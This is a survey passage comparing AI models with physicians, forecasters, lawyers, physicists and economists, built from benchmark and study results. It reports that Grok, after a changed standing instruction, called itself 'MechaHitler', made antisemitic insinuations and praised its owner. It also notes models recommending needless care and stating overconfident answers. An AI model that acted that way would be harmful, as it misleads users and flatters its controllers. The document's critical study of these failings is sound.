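A tendency to recommend extra care matters most in triage. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models and ten physicians to make three yes-or-no decisions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, whether to see a clinician in person, and whether a test, scan or referral was needed. The correct answer was the majority vote of three physicians, so the physicians were partly graded against their own answers. GPT-4o still scored 91.7%, compared with 90.5% for the physicians.

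But most of the five models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The models were also more easily swayed by wording. When the researchers rewrote some cases to make the patient sound more emotional or colloquial, without changing the symptoms, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. In case the rewriting had accidentally changed the medical facts, they repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. Averaged over all the kinds of rewriting, including changes to the patient's gender, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed.

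All five models were old or small by the time the study appeared in September 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent. The result still matters for interpreting other comparisons, because nearly all of them present each case only once, in neat medical prose, which is not how a frightened patient writes.

Extra caution can be reasonable, but a full clinic may have to turn away someone sicker to see the extra patients.

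### General models and medical ones

General-purpose models did better than tools made for medicine in a Nature Medicine study, according to the oncologist Ido Wolf in The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*. The researchers compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that doctors use to look up clinical questions. On 500 exam-style questions, Gemini scored 97.4% and GPT 94.2%, while the two medical tools scored about 89%. On 100 questions that clinicians had asked during their work, physicians also preferred the general models' answers.

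Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) then reached the opposite conclusion in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without naming the tools. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate.

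Neither study is conclusive. OpenEvidence itself ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. The Nature Medicine study had only 12 physician graders, all from one institution, and apparently did not match them to questions in their specialties. Answer length also mattered, since every tool did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its pairings.

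The most interesting difference between the studies is where their questions came from. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence, while the real questions in the Nature Medicine study came from a version of ChatGPT an institution provided to its staff. Clinicians may take different kinds of questions to different tools, so each tool may have done better on the kinds they thought it suited. This can't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also did better on a separate public set of health questions, though by a smaller margin.

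Some medical AI systems run on general-purpose models. AMIE is a general Gemini model with detailed instructions and no extra medical training, and Microsoft's system ran on o3. MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, was the least accurate of the five models in the triage study on the original wording, although it was also among the least affected by rewording. A medical label is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

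### How the more accurate source can do more harm

An accuracy score counts every error equally, even though some errors harm patients more than others. Suppose a model and a doctor each assess the same 1,000 people with headaches, 10 of whom have bleeding in the brain, and decide who needs an urgent scan.

| | Missed bleeds | Needless scans | Correct decisions | Harm, if one missed bleed is as bad as 100 needless scans |
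|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 45 | 95% | 545 |
| Doctor | 1 | 99 | 90% | 199 |

The model makes half as many mistakes as the doctor but can do nearly three times as much harm if missed bleeds are bad enough. Suppose a missed bleed is as bad as w needless scans. The model's 5 missed bleeds and 45 needless scans then add up to a harm of 5w + 45, and the doctor's 1 missed bleed and 99 needless scans add up to w + 99. These totals are equal when w is 13.5, so anyone who thinks a missed bleed is worse than 13.5 needless scans should prefer the doctor, despite her lower score.

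The numbers in that example are invented, and the roles could be reversed. In the triage study, the models erred on the side of too much care. In Johannesburg, the models gave fewer dangerous answers than the ward staff. Google's models made major errors, such as an unsafe dose or a missed emergency, in under 1% of answers to the guideline cases, compared with 2% for the nine primary care doctors, who answered a smaller set of cases. These studies therefore show no sign that models make serious errors more often than doctors. But the model had no significant advantage on the one measure that Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues aimed directly at dangerous diagnoses, which included only 18 assessments from the model.

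Small studies reveal little about rare errors. If a model made a catastrophic mistake with one patient in 1,000, a test on 76 patients would miss it 93% of the time. Even a perfect record over 300 patients would only rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 1%. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate the chance of serious harm from misdiagnosis at under 0.1% per visit. To reliably detect a difference between a rate of 0.1% for a model and 0.2% for a doctor, by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need more than 20,000 visits for each, far more than any of the studies above included.

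Rare errors may also be spread across patients differently with a model than with individual doctors. A doctor who doesn't know a disease puts her own patients at risk, and the next doctor may well recognise it, but a model with the same gap would miss it in every hospital that used it. Switching models might not help much, since in Johannesburg the models tended to do badly on the same cases, with a typical correlation of about 0.59 between their scores. A health system that replaced its doctors' first opinions with a model's might have fewer mistakes overall, but with more of them affecting the same kind of patient.

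## How do models compare with experts in forecasting, law and science?

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, whereas in medicine the reference standard is sometimes just another doctor's opinion. If someone gives a 70% chance that a company will file for a stock market listing before 15 March, anyone can look up on 15 March whether it did.

Forecasting comparisons also avoid the problem of leaked test questions, which can spoil almost any other comparison. A model whose training data included a test's answers may remember them. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new legal questions, and a fifth of the questions on a test have leaked. If the model gets all the leaked ones right, it scores 76%. A lawyer who can answer 75% of new questions then looks slightly worse than the model, even though she is better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that questions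 about the future can't leak in this way because nobody knows the answers yet.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill an 80% chance of passing. If it passes, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it fails, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

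Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If bills like this one pass 80% of the time, a forecaster who always says 80% will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Always saying 60% would average 0.20, and so would always saying 100%, because a fifth of those forecasts would score 1. To get well below 0.16, she would have to know something about which bills will fail.

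### ForecastBench

Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate records in the forecasting tournaments that Philip Tetlock helped to run after his study of political experts. Many have no credential in the subjects they forecast. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, generated from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market" questions, taken from sites where crowds estimate the chances of real events.

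In 2024 the superforecasters clearly beat the best model. By July 2026, the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from theirs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the measured one would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

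The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems have answered different questions since, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in very little time and without teammates, although they do best in teams. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human score from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

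A second difficulty is that forecasters see the crowd's estimate, or market price, for each market question before they answer. ForecastBench reports scores on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for difficulty, on which always answering 50% scores about 50. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who submitted the market price unchanged would score 70.9. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than 70.9.

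Plain models that have no research tools do much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without it, and Dominus found that they typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without. This doesn't make the comparison unfair to the superforecasters, who used the price too. But part of any score on these questions comes from the crowd's judgment, and a system that does well with that help might do worse on a question that no crowd has considered, such as whether a particular reader's employer will close her office.

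Testing models on past events avoids the wait for outcomes but makes it possible again for answers to leak to the model. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that had a Brier score of 0.108 on already resolved questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers acknowledged that some web searches might have revealed the outcomes, and estimated that this affected 1.65% of search results. Even a few leaked answers could account for the system's 0.003 lead.

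### Bots against professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which humans and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. The scoring favours whichever team gave a higher probability to what happened.

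| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals (0 is a tie) | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result was as close to a tie between models and the best human forecasters as anyone could expect from a tournament of this size (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026). Any claim that the humans are clearly ahead is now out of date.

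These are team scores, but individual professionals still tend to outperform individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. Adding more bots to a team does not always help, either. Wilson found that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 because the weaker bots lowered its score.

Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot a question isn't using one of the ten best bots. In the spring Metaculus also entered dozens of its own bots, which gave various general models a news summary and a standard prompt, and only one finished in the top 20. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. In November he expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

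AI systems probably already forecast better than most ordinary forecasters. A system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete together. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports these results in *Tetlock Among the Machines* but compares them to exhibition matches, because the Cup is not a strict head-to-head test.

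Few studies compare models with credentialed experts in the relevant field. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports forecasts of six political events by experts and three AI systems, but gives no accuracy scores. For now the evidence is indirect. The average expert in Tetlock's study barely beat random guessing, so a system that matches superforecasters would probably beat such an expert on similar questions. It might not beat a specialist on questions where specialist knowledge helps most.

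### Legal research

Lawyers also make forecasts, such as whether a court will uphold a contract, but most legal work consists of finding the law that applies and explaining what it means. *VLAIR*, a legal research report from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialised legal products on 200 questions about US law. The lawyers all came from one firm and had experience of research for clients. They had up to two weeks and could use anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

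The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy made up half of each score, and the products averaged 80% on it, compared with 71% for the lawyers (Scott, 2025, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*). Another 40% was for citing relevant and valid sources, on which the specialised products averaged 76%, ChatGPT 70% and the lawyers 68%.

Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the lead, because law firms wrote the questions for the study and the vendors never saw them. A model may well have read the statutes and cases, but looking those up is part of the task. Selection is a bigger worry, because vendors could withdraw their products before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor didn't want its results made public, so the products that remained may be better than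 average.

The grading may also have penalised lawyers for being brief. Lawyers got fewer zeros than the products but more often gave correct answers that earned only partial marks. Vals AI attributes the partial marks to short, direct answers that left out something on the marking list. A client might prefer such an answer.

According to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), 16 professors wrote 40 questions that contract law students might ask, answered them, and then compared answers without knowing which were human. The researchers had matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. The professors preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. On average, the models beat the professors, though the best professor did about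 as well as the models. The study measured professors' preferences, so a persuasive mistake that fooled most of them would have counted in the model's favour.

Blind grading also has limits. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, a test on Indian law exams, graders often suspected from an answer's style that a model had written it. Competent graders may also disagree on substance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, describes a newer set of 413 US research questions. Attorneys' marks on it agreed with a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple-choice exams like the Colombian one avoid this disagreement, but they don't test whether the test-taker can find the right case.

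### Drafting and invented authorities

Models also did well at drafting contracts. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports that lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer did so 70% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 AI tools, did so 73.3% of the time. The test had only 30 tasks, so if the best lawyer attempted all of them, the model produced just one more reliable draft than the lawyer.

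A model can know the law and still break the strict rules of form for court documents. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) included one model-written draft in a pilot, and the grader found it "not evaluable" because it had so many formal defects. One draft by an older model is weak evidence, but an argument can't help the client if the court refuses to accept the document.

The best-known fault of models in legal work is inventing cases. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that in early tests, general-purpose chatbots gave false information on 58% to 82% of legal queries, and specialised research tools did so on at least one in six. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) reports that Westlaw's specialised tool answered accurately only 42% of the time.

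Magesh's figures include any answer that makes a false statement or wrongly says that a source supports a claim, not only answers that invent cases. The second error is harder to catch than an invented case, because a quick search will show that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it contradicts the claim.

The early rates come from tests of products that developers have since replaced, and those tests didn't compare the products with lawyers. The Vals study did include lawyers, but its single score for sources combined invented, misdescribed and merely weak authorities. So we can't say how often a current model invents or misdescribes an authority compared with a practising lawyer. Even if the model's rate were lower, lawyers would still need to check its citations, because courts punish lawyers who file invented ones, whatever tool produced them.

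### Fifty physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems that specialists in theoretical physics contributed, from areas as different as fluid flow and quantum gravity. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33 each.

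The physicists who wrote the problems did not compete against Astra, so there is no human score to compare with its 98%, but the grading was almost as informative. The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right. These experts had chosen the problems and often had working code from an earlier paper, so the test strongly favored them.

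The corrected answers may still contain errors, because the known ones came to light when the model disagreed with an expert. If Astra and an expert made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check. Some solutions may also have leaked. As far as the researchers know, none was publicly available during the tests, but some experts had used AI tools to help work them out.

Without web access, Astra still solved 46 problems, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, because many of the problems depend on formulas that a person would have to look up. Recalling formulas is a fair use of memory, unlike recalling the test's answers. Each model took each test only once, so a difference of three problems could be due to chance.

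One of the problems concerned a kind of black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime, and an earlier paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. An author of that paper needed about a day to adapt the calculation, and the researchers estimate that other experts would have needed several days. Astra solved the four-dimensional problem. Two weaker models found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that an expert would have spotted at once. On another problem, Opus 5.5 used starting values from a published paper it had looked up instead of the ones in the question.

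AI agents have also solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. On such problems, the models have outperformed the whole profession. If a proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so people don't need to trust the model to accept the result.

### Predicting experimental results

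Models already outperformed neuroscientists in 2024 on BrainBench, a test that Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour. The test paired abstracts of recent neuroscience papers with versions that had altered results, for example with activity in a brain region falling instead of rising. Guessing would identify the original half the time. The 171 neuroscientists who took part, from doctoral students to professors, picked it 63% of the time, and the models averaged 81%.

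The models chose whichever version they calculated to be the more probable text, so a model trained on the paper might have picked the true abstract because it had memorised it. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation and found none. The test was easier than real prediction because the models only had to pick the true one of two finished abstracts, while a neuroscientist planning an experiment has to think of the possible results herself.

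### Which tasks favour a model?

Models have an advantage when more reading would help answer a question than a person has time for. De Neufville writes that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. A human forecaster who lacks the time or the language has to rely on judgement, which de Neufville now thinks matters less in forecasting than he used to believe.

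Breadth also helps models in comparisons with individual experts. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, so any one expert would be outside her specialty on most of them.

Models' advantage shrinks when part of the work is deciding what the question means. The one physics problem that Astra missed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and solving it required a loose reading of the question's terms. In the Vals study, lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI suggests that context and judgement were the reason. Good Judgment found that models asked to write forecasting questions wrote ambiguous ones or assumed data that didn't exist. Physicists make a similar complaint about the research problems that models propose, based on impressions rather than measurements.

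Developers can also train models on questions with checkable answers, so scores on these tests may overstate how well a model does on other questions. The most practical of these other questions are often conditional. Alexander points out that AI forecasters have proved themselves on questions such as whether a party will win an election, but researchers still need to learn how well these forecasters can predict what would happen if it won. A client deciding whether to sue needs this kind of conditional forecast. As with a choice between two treatments, she will never learn how the other option would have turned out.

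## How well do models report expert consensus, and what happens where there is none?

A cardiologist who tells a patient that statins prevent heart attacks is mostly reporting the work of other researchers, who ran the trials, looked for faults in one another's methods and argued about the results until nearly everyone in the field accepted the conclusion. The patient has good reason to believe her because that conclusion has survived criticism. On this view, people should trust an individual expert because she represents the expert consensus.

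This argument counts against language models in one way, because a model that outscores a doctor on a test has not outperformed the medical profession, which wrote most of what the model learned about medicine. But the argument also weakens the doctor's claim to trust. If she deserves trust because she speaks for her profession, a source that reported the profession's consensus more accurately would deserve more. She may have trained twenty years ago, or hold a minority view, as Peter Duesberg did on the cause of AIDS. Her patients often can't tell when she is giving her own view rather than the profession's.

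A good spokesman for a field also says how widely its experts share a view. "Economists think so" is a fair report when 95% of economists accept a claim, but it is misleading when 45% do, even if they are the largest group.

### Dan Williams's case for models

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that models are pulling public opinion back towards expert views. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) attributes the word "technocratising" for this effect to his March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026) quotes him contrasting models with social media, which he says moved influence away from experts and editors and towards whatever large audiences already believed.

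Williams's explanation is partly commercial. Social media companies make money from attention, and alarming or divisive posts attract a lot of it. AI companies are trying to sell expert-level help, and they risk their reputations and possibly lawsuits if their products give people dangerous falsehoods. Williams also thinks models are better placed to persuade. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he says a model can politely take someone through the evidence and answer their particular doubts, which no newspaper or broadcaster can do.

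The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather gives a more technical reason in Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*. Pretraining makes common, consistent answers more probable than rare ones, and post-training narrows many plausible replies to one that people tend to prefer. A search engine offers competing links, so someone who distrusts vaccines can soon find a site that agrees with them. A model usually gives a single answer, and a user has to work quite hard to get one outside the scientific mainstream on climate change or vaccines.

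Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of models. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch has since tested it in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, comparing the most widely used chatbots with tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society. He reports strong support for the idea that chatbots make opinion less polarised and more expert-led. Language Log mentions contrary evidence from reports of "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to have fed a user's delusions.

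### What if the consensus is wrong?

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium caused most of them, and the profession took about a decade to accept that they were right. A language model trained on the medical literature of 1985 would have reported the acid theory, and so would nearly every gastroenterologist. The fallibility of consensus is a reason to prefer an individual doctor only if she is better than her profession at noticing its mistakes. A few doctors are, but a patient who can't evaluate the evidence can't reliably tell a dissenter like Marshall from one like Peter Duesberg, the biologist who wrongly denied that HIV causes AIDS.

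Another problem, raised in the philosophy of science paper *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, is that "consensus" covers several kinds of agreement. Experts may all have reached the same conclusion from the evidence, or some may still have doubts but accept a joint statement because governments need advice and their objections got a fair hearing. Accepting a statement despite doubts suggests that the experts found a workable compromise, but it is only weak evidence that the statement is true. Sometimes the agreement looks unanimous because nobody counted the dissenters. A model that repeats the statement usually omits this history, although a well-connected expert might know it.

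The paper also discusses the philosopher Peter Vickers's view that the public can be confident some scientific claims will never be overturned, such as that the Sun is a star and that DNA is a double helix. The paper argues that such claims are secure partly because the questions were easy, and that few political arguments depend on them. A model's accuracy on these claims is little evidence of how well it handles questions about the effects of a minimum wage.

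According to Hvylya, Williams accepts that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that models might reduce the variety of opinion in society. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) summarises research showing that language models make academic writing, professional communication and visual art more uniform. Uniform opinion would be especially dangerous in science, where a mistaken consensus is corrected only if somebody doubts it and others listen. If every doctor in 1985 had checked a model before treating an ulcer, fewer would have tried antibiotics, and the evidence for them would have arrived later.

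That harms everyone in the long run, but it doesn't give a patient today a reason to pick the less accurate source. She can reasonably want her own doctor to follow the consensus and also want a few researchers to challenge it.

### Who controls the spokesman?

A company can also change what its model tells people. According to Hausfather, Elon Musk's AI company xAI tried to make its model Grok less "woke" in 2025 by adding a standing instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Soon afterwards, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and making insinuations about Jews. Hausfather thinks the training text that people label politically incorrect includes a lot of racist and antisemitic writing, and that the instruction made all of it more likely to influence Grok's answers.

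He sees two possible lessons. Companies can easily tamper with their models, but tampering may have side effects so embarrassing that customers leave. The second lesson is less reassuring than it sounds, because everyone noticed "MechaHitler", and hardly anyone would notice a slight tilt in answers about one company's products. Hausfather found that Grok generally behaved reasonably until someone asked about its owner, whom it rated fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. (It remained accurate on climate change, vaccines and evolution.)

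Roper objects that models merely replace newspaper owners with AI company owners, who have even less interest in challenging the powerful. He adds that Google has begun testing a feature that rewrites news headlines, which could change the evidence that people and models see.

Doctors and economists can also be influenced by whoever pays them, but a drug company has to win over doctors one at a time, and some will refuse. One changed instruction reaches every user of a model the same day. Comparing models from rival companies helps protect against this kind of distortion, since xAI's instruction had no effect on the answers from Google's models.

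### Fifteen models and 885 economic propositions

Economics is an unusually good field for testing how well models report expert opinion, because a research centre at the University of Chicago has polled leading economists since 2011. The economists rate propositions on subjects such as trade, taxes and financial regulation on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and score their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) collected 45,983 responses from 179 economists to 885 propositions, then told 15 models from five companies to answer the same propositions as an expert academic economist.

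A model's answer counted as a match if it was the same as the economists' most common answer. The 15 models matched between 45.2% and 64.6% of the time, and about 58% on average. Individual economists matched their panel's most common answer only 52.4% of the time, so 13 of the models were closer to the consensus than a typical panel member. The comparison gave the economists a small advantage, because each one's vote helped decide which answer was most common.

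| Source | Matched the most common answer | Average stated confidence (out of 10) | Confidence minus match rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 8.5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 6.7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 6.5 | 6 |
| Individual economists | 52.4% | 5.8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 7.3 | 21 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 8.4 | 39 |

The match rates count "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers, which makes the models look worse. The economists strongly agreed 13.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the models. Counting answers one step apart as matches raises the rates to between 78% and 97%, but that is too generous because it treats "uncertain" as a match for "agree".

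The rates also overstate how much the models know. "Agree" was the most common answer overall, making up about 41% of the economists' opinions, so a source that answered "agree" to everything would probably match quite often without knowing any economics. Most models did know more than that, because their answers correlated with the economists' average opinion across the 885 propositions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.78. A source that always gave the same answer would show no correlation.

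### What happens when economists disagree?

The models matched the economists less often on propositions from after 2019, mainly because the economists disagreed more about them. Gürdal and Torul first considered whether the models knew less about recent events. When they accounted for how divided and uncertain the economists were about each proposition, about three quarters of the decline over time disappeared, and the rest could easily be due to chance.

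Part of this result follows from the scoring. Suppose 40 economists vote on a proposition, and 16 agree, 15 are uncertain and 9 disagree. "Agree" becomes the right answer by one vote, and a model that answers "uncertain" is scored as wrong. Any source would do badly on a set of such propositions, including the economists, 60% of whom did not answer "agree" in this example.

The models' stated confidence is harder to justify. It averaged 7.5 out of 10 across all 15 models, compared with 5.8 for the economists. On some of the most disputed topics in finance and macroeconomics, the match rate fell below 40% while confidence stayed high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its stated confidence the most when economists were divided, while Grok 4.1 barely changed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered "uncertain" a third of the time, compared with 0.7% for Grok 4.1.

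Yet 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated overall than the economists. To measure calibration, Gürdal and Torul grouped each source's answers by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that matched. The average difference was 22 percentage points for economists, 6 for GPT-5.2 and 39 for Grok 4.1. The models did well because most of the propositions were fairly settled, and their confidence on those was roughly right.

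The economists did badly for a different reason. They matched the majority more often as their confidence rose, but only up to a point, and the most confident matched it less often than the moderately confident. Gürdal and Torul suggest that an economist who is certain is often certain that the majority is wrong. This counts as poor calibration only if the majority is right. The economists' confidence was graded by how often they matched the majority, but nobody had asked them how likely they were to do so.

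The models' answers also understated how much economists disagree. On average, two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the most disputed third of the propositions, models agreed 61.0% of the time and economists 31.2%. Someone who asked three models about one of these propositions could easily get the same answer three times and conclude that economists had settled it. Choosing models from different companies made almost no difference to how often they agreed, as in the studies of correlated errors described earlier.

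Thirteen of the 15 models were more likely to agree with Nobel laureates than with other panel members on the same proposition, by between 0.7 and 3 percentage points. All 15 matched the American panel more often than the European one, so a European who asks a model what economists think may get an answer that leans slightly too far towards American economists' views.

Gürdal and Torul also looked for a political lean in the models and got contradictory results. Most models' answers matched those of economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour free markets, slightly more often than the researchers' controls would predict. But when the researchers compared the models' written reasons with simulated opinions of three famous economists, 14 of the 15 models leaned towards the more interventionist side. Claude had written the simulated opinions, so the second result may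 mostly reflect how Claude wrote them.

### What the economists' votes can't settle

A model can match the panel and still be wrong, as was true with the medical panels. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge this limitation, which matters most on the disputed propositions, where the most common view might be held by well under half the panel.

The researchers also tested the models under restrictive conditions. They gave every model the same single prompt and asked for only one or two sentences of explanation. They also switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, for every model that allowed it. The two DeepSeek models that always use extended reasoning matched the economists 56.1% and 51.6% of the time, so it doesn't obviously improve agreement. It might instead lead a model to a well-argued minority view. Newer models have since replaced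 the best ones tested.

A larger problem for the argument from consensus is that the prompt asked each model for its own answer as an economist, not for the panel's views. To test whether a model can report consensus, researchers could ask it what share of the panel would choose each answer and compare its estimates with the real votes. A model could do very well on that test even if its own opinion were eccentric. The economists might also be much better at predicting their colleagues' votes than at matching them with their own.

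Models may have matched some of the economists' answers from memory. Gürdal and Torul compared propositions from just before and just after two older models' training cutoffs. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose after the cutoff by about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale, while Claude 3 Haiku's didn't change measurably. Remembering what economists have said is a good way to report their views, but it fails on questions they have not yet discussed in public.

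### Cancer specialists and surgeons

Models follow medical opinion in a similar way. Every two years, breast cancer specialists meet at the St. Gallen conference to vote on treatment questions that the evidence has not settled. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested four models on 81 questions from the 2025 meeting. Between 61 and 69 specialists had voted on each question. Three of the models had reasoning or web search switched on. The researchers ran the test before the votes were published, so the models could not have looked them up.

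The four models chose the specialists' most common answer on 54% to 64% of the questions, compared with about 30% expected from guessing. They agreed with the panel 75% to 100% of the time when it was nearly unanimous, and less than half the time when it was badly split. Another comparison, *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*, used questions from the same series of conferences and found 60% to 64% agreement for three models.

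Unlike the economists' audit, Oseledchyk and colleagues' study also examined the models' reasons. An oncologist on the team read them for the 40 questions where at most two models had matched the panel. He judged that the models had reasoned badly or missed evidence on 18 questions, and that their choice was a defensible alternative on 14. On the other 8, he thought their reasons contained an insight that the panel had given too little weight. By his assessment, more than half of the disagreements were not clear mistakes by the models.

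One reader's verdicts are not conclusive, and he was generous at least once. In one of the eight "insightful" cases, he gave all four models credit for raising the possibility of less treatment, although they had misapplied the entry criteria of two drug trials. The models also made serious mistakes. In seven scenarios, none of them mentioned a major trial of the drugs in question, although one had used it correctly elsewhere. A specialist who had used the trial in one case would be unlikely to forget it in the others.

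*Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish what experts accept from what they don't. Seventy-seven spine surgeons took part in a Delphi process to decide what studies of endoscopic disc surgery should always report. A Delphi process is a survey in several rounds in which experts reconsider items that fail to win enough support. The researchers put 166 of the items to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

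The models ranked the items in roughly the same order as the surgeons, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.71, but between 81% and 96% of their answers were "agree" or "strongly agree". All three models endorsed 31 items that fewer than half the surgeons wanted, such as the forceps used in the operation, which only 30% thought worth reporting. There was only one item that the surgeons strongly supported and the models did not endorse.

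The wording of the request explains some of this. When the researchers asked for a single digit on a sample of 40 items, the share of approving answers fell from 95% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 85% to 70% for Gemini, and hardly changed for Claude. Users may therefore get a better account of surgical opinion by asking which of two things is more important than by asking whether one thing is important.

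### Script concordance tests

Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to assess judgement in cases where doctors reasonably disagree. The candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns a new fact and rates how it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis or treatment, on a five-point scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely".

The scoring allows more than one answer to earn credit. Usually, experienced doctors take the test first, and each answer earns credit in proportion to how many of them chose it, with a full mark for the most common answer. If five of ten doctors answer "more likely", three "neither" and two "much more likely", then "more likely" earns one mark, "neither" earns 3/5 and "much more likely" earns 2/5.

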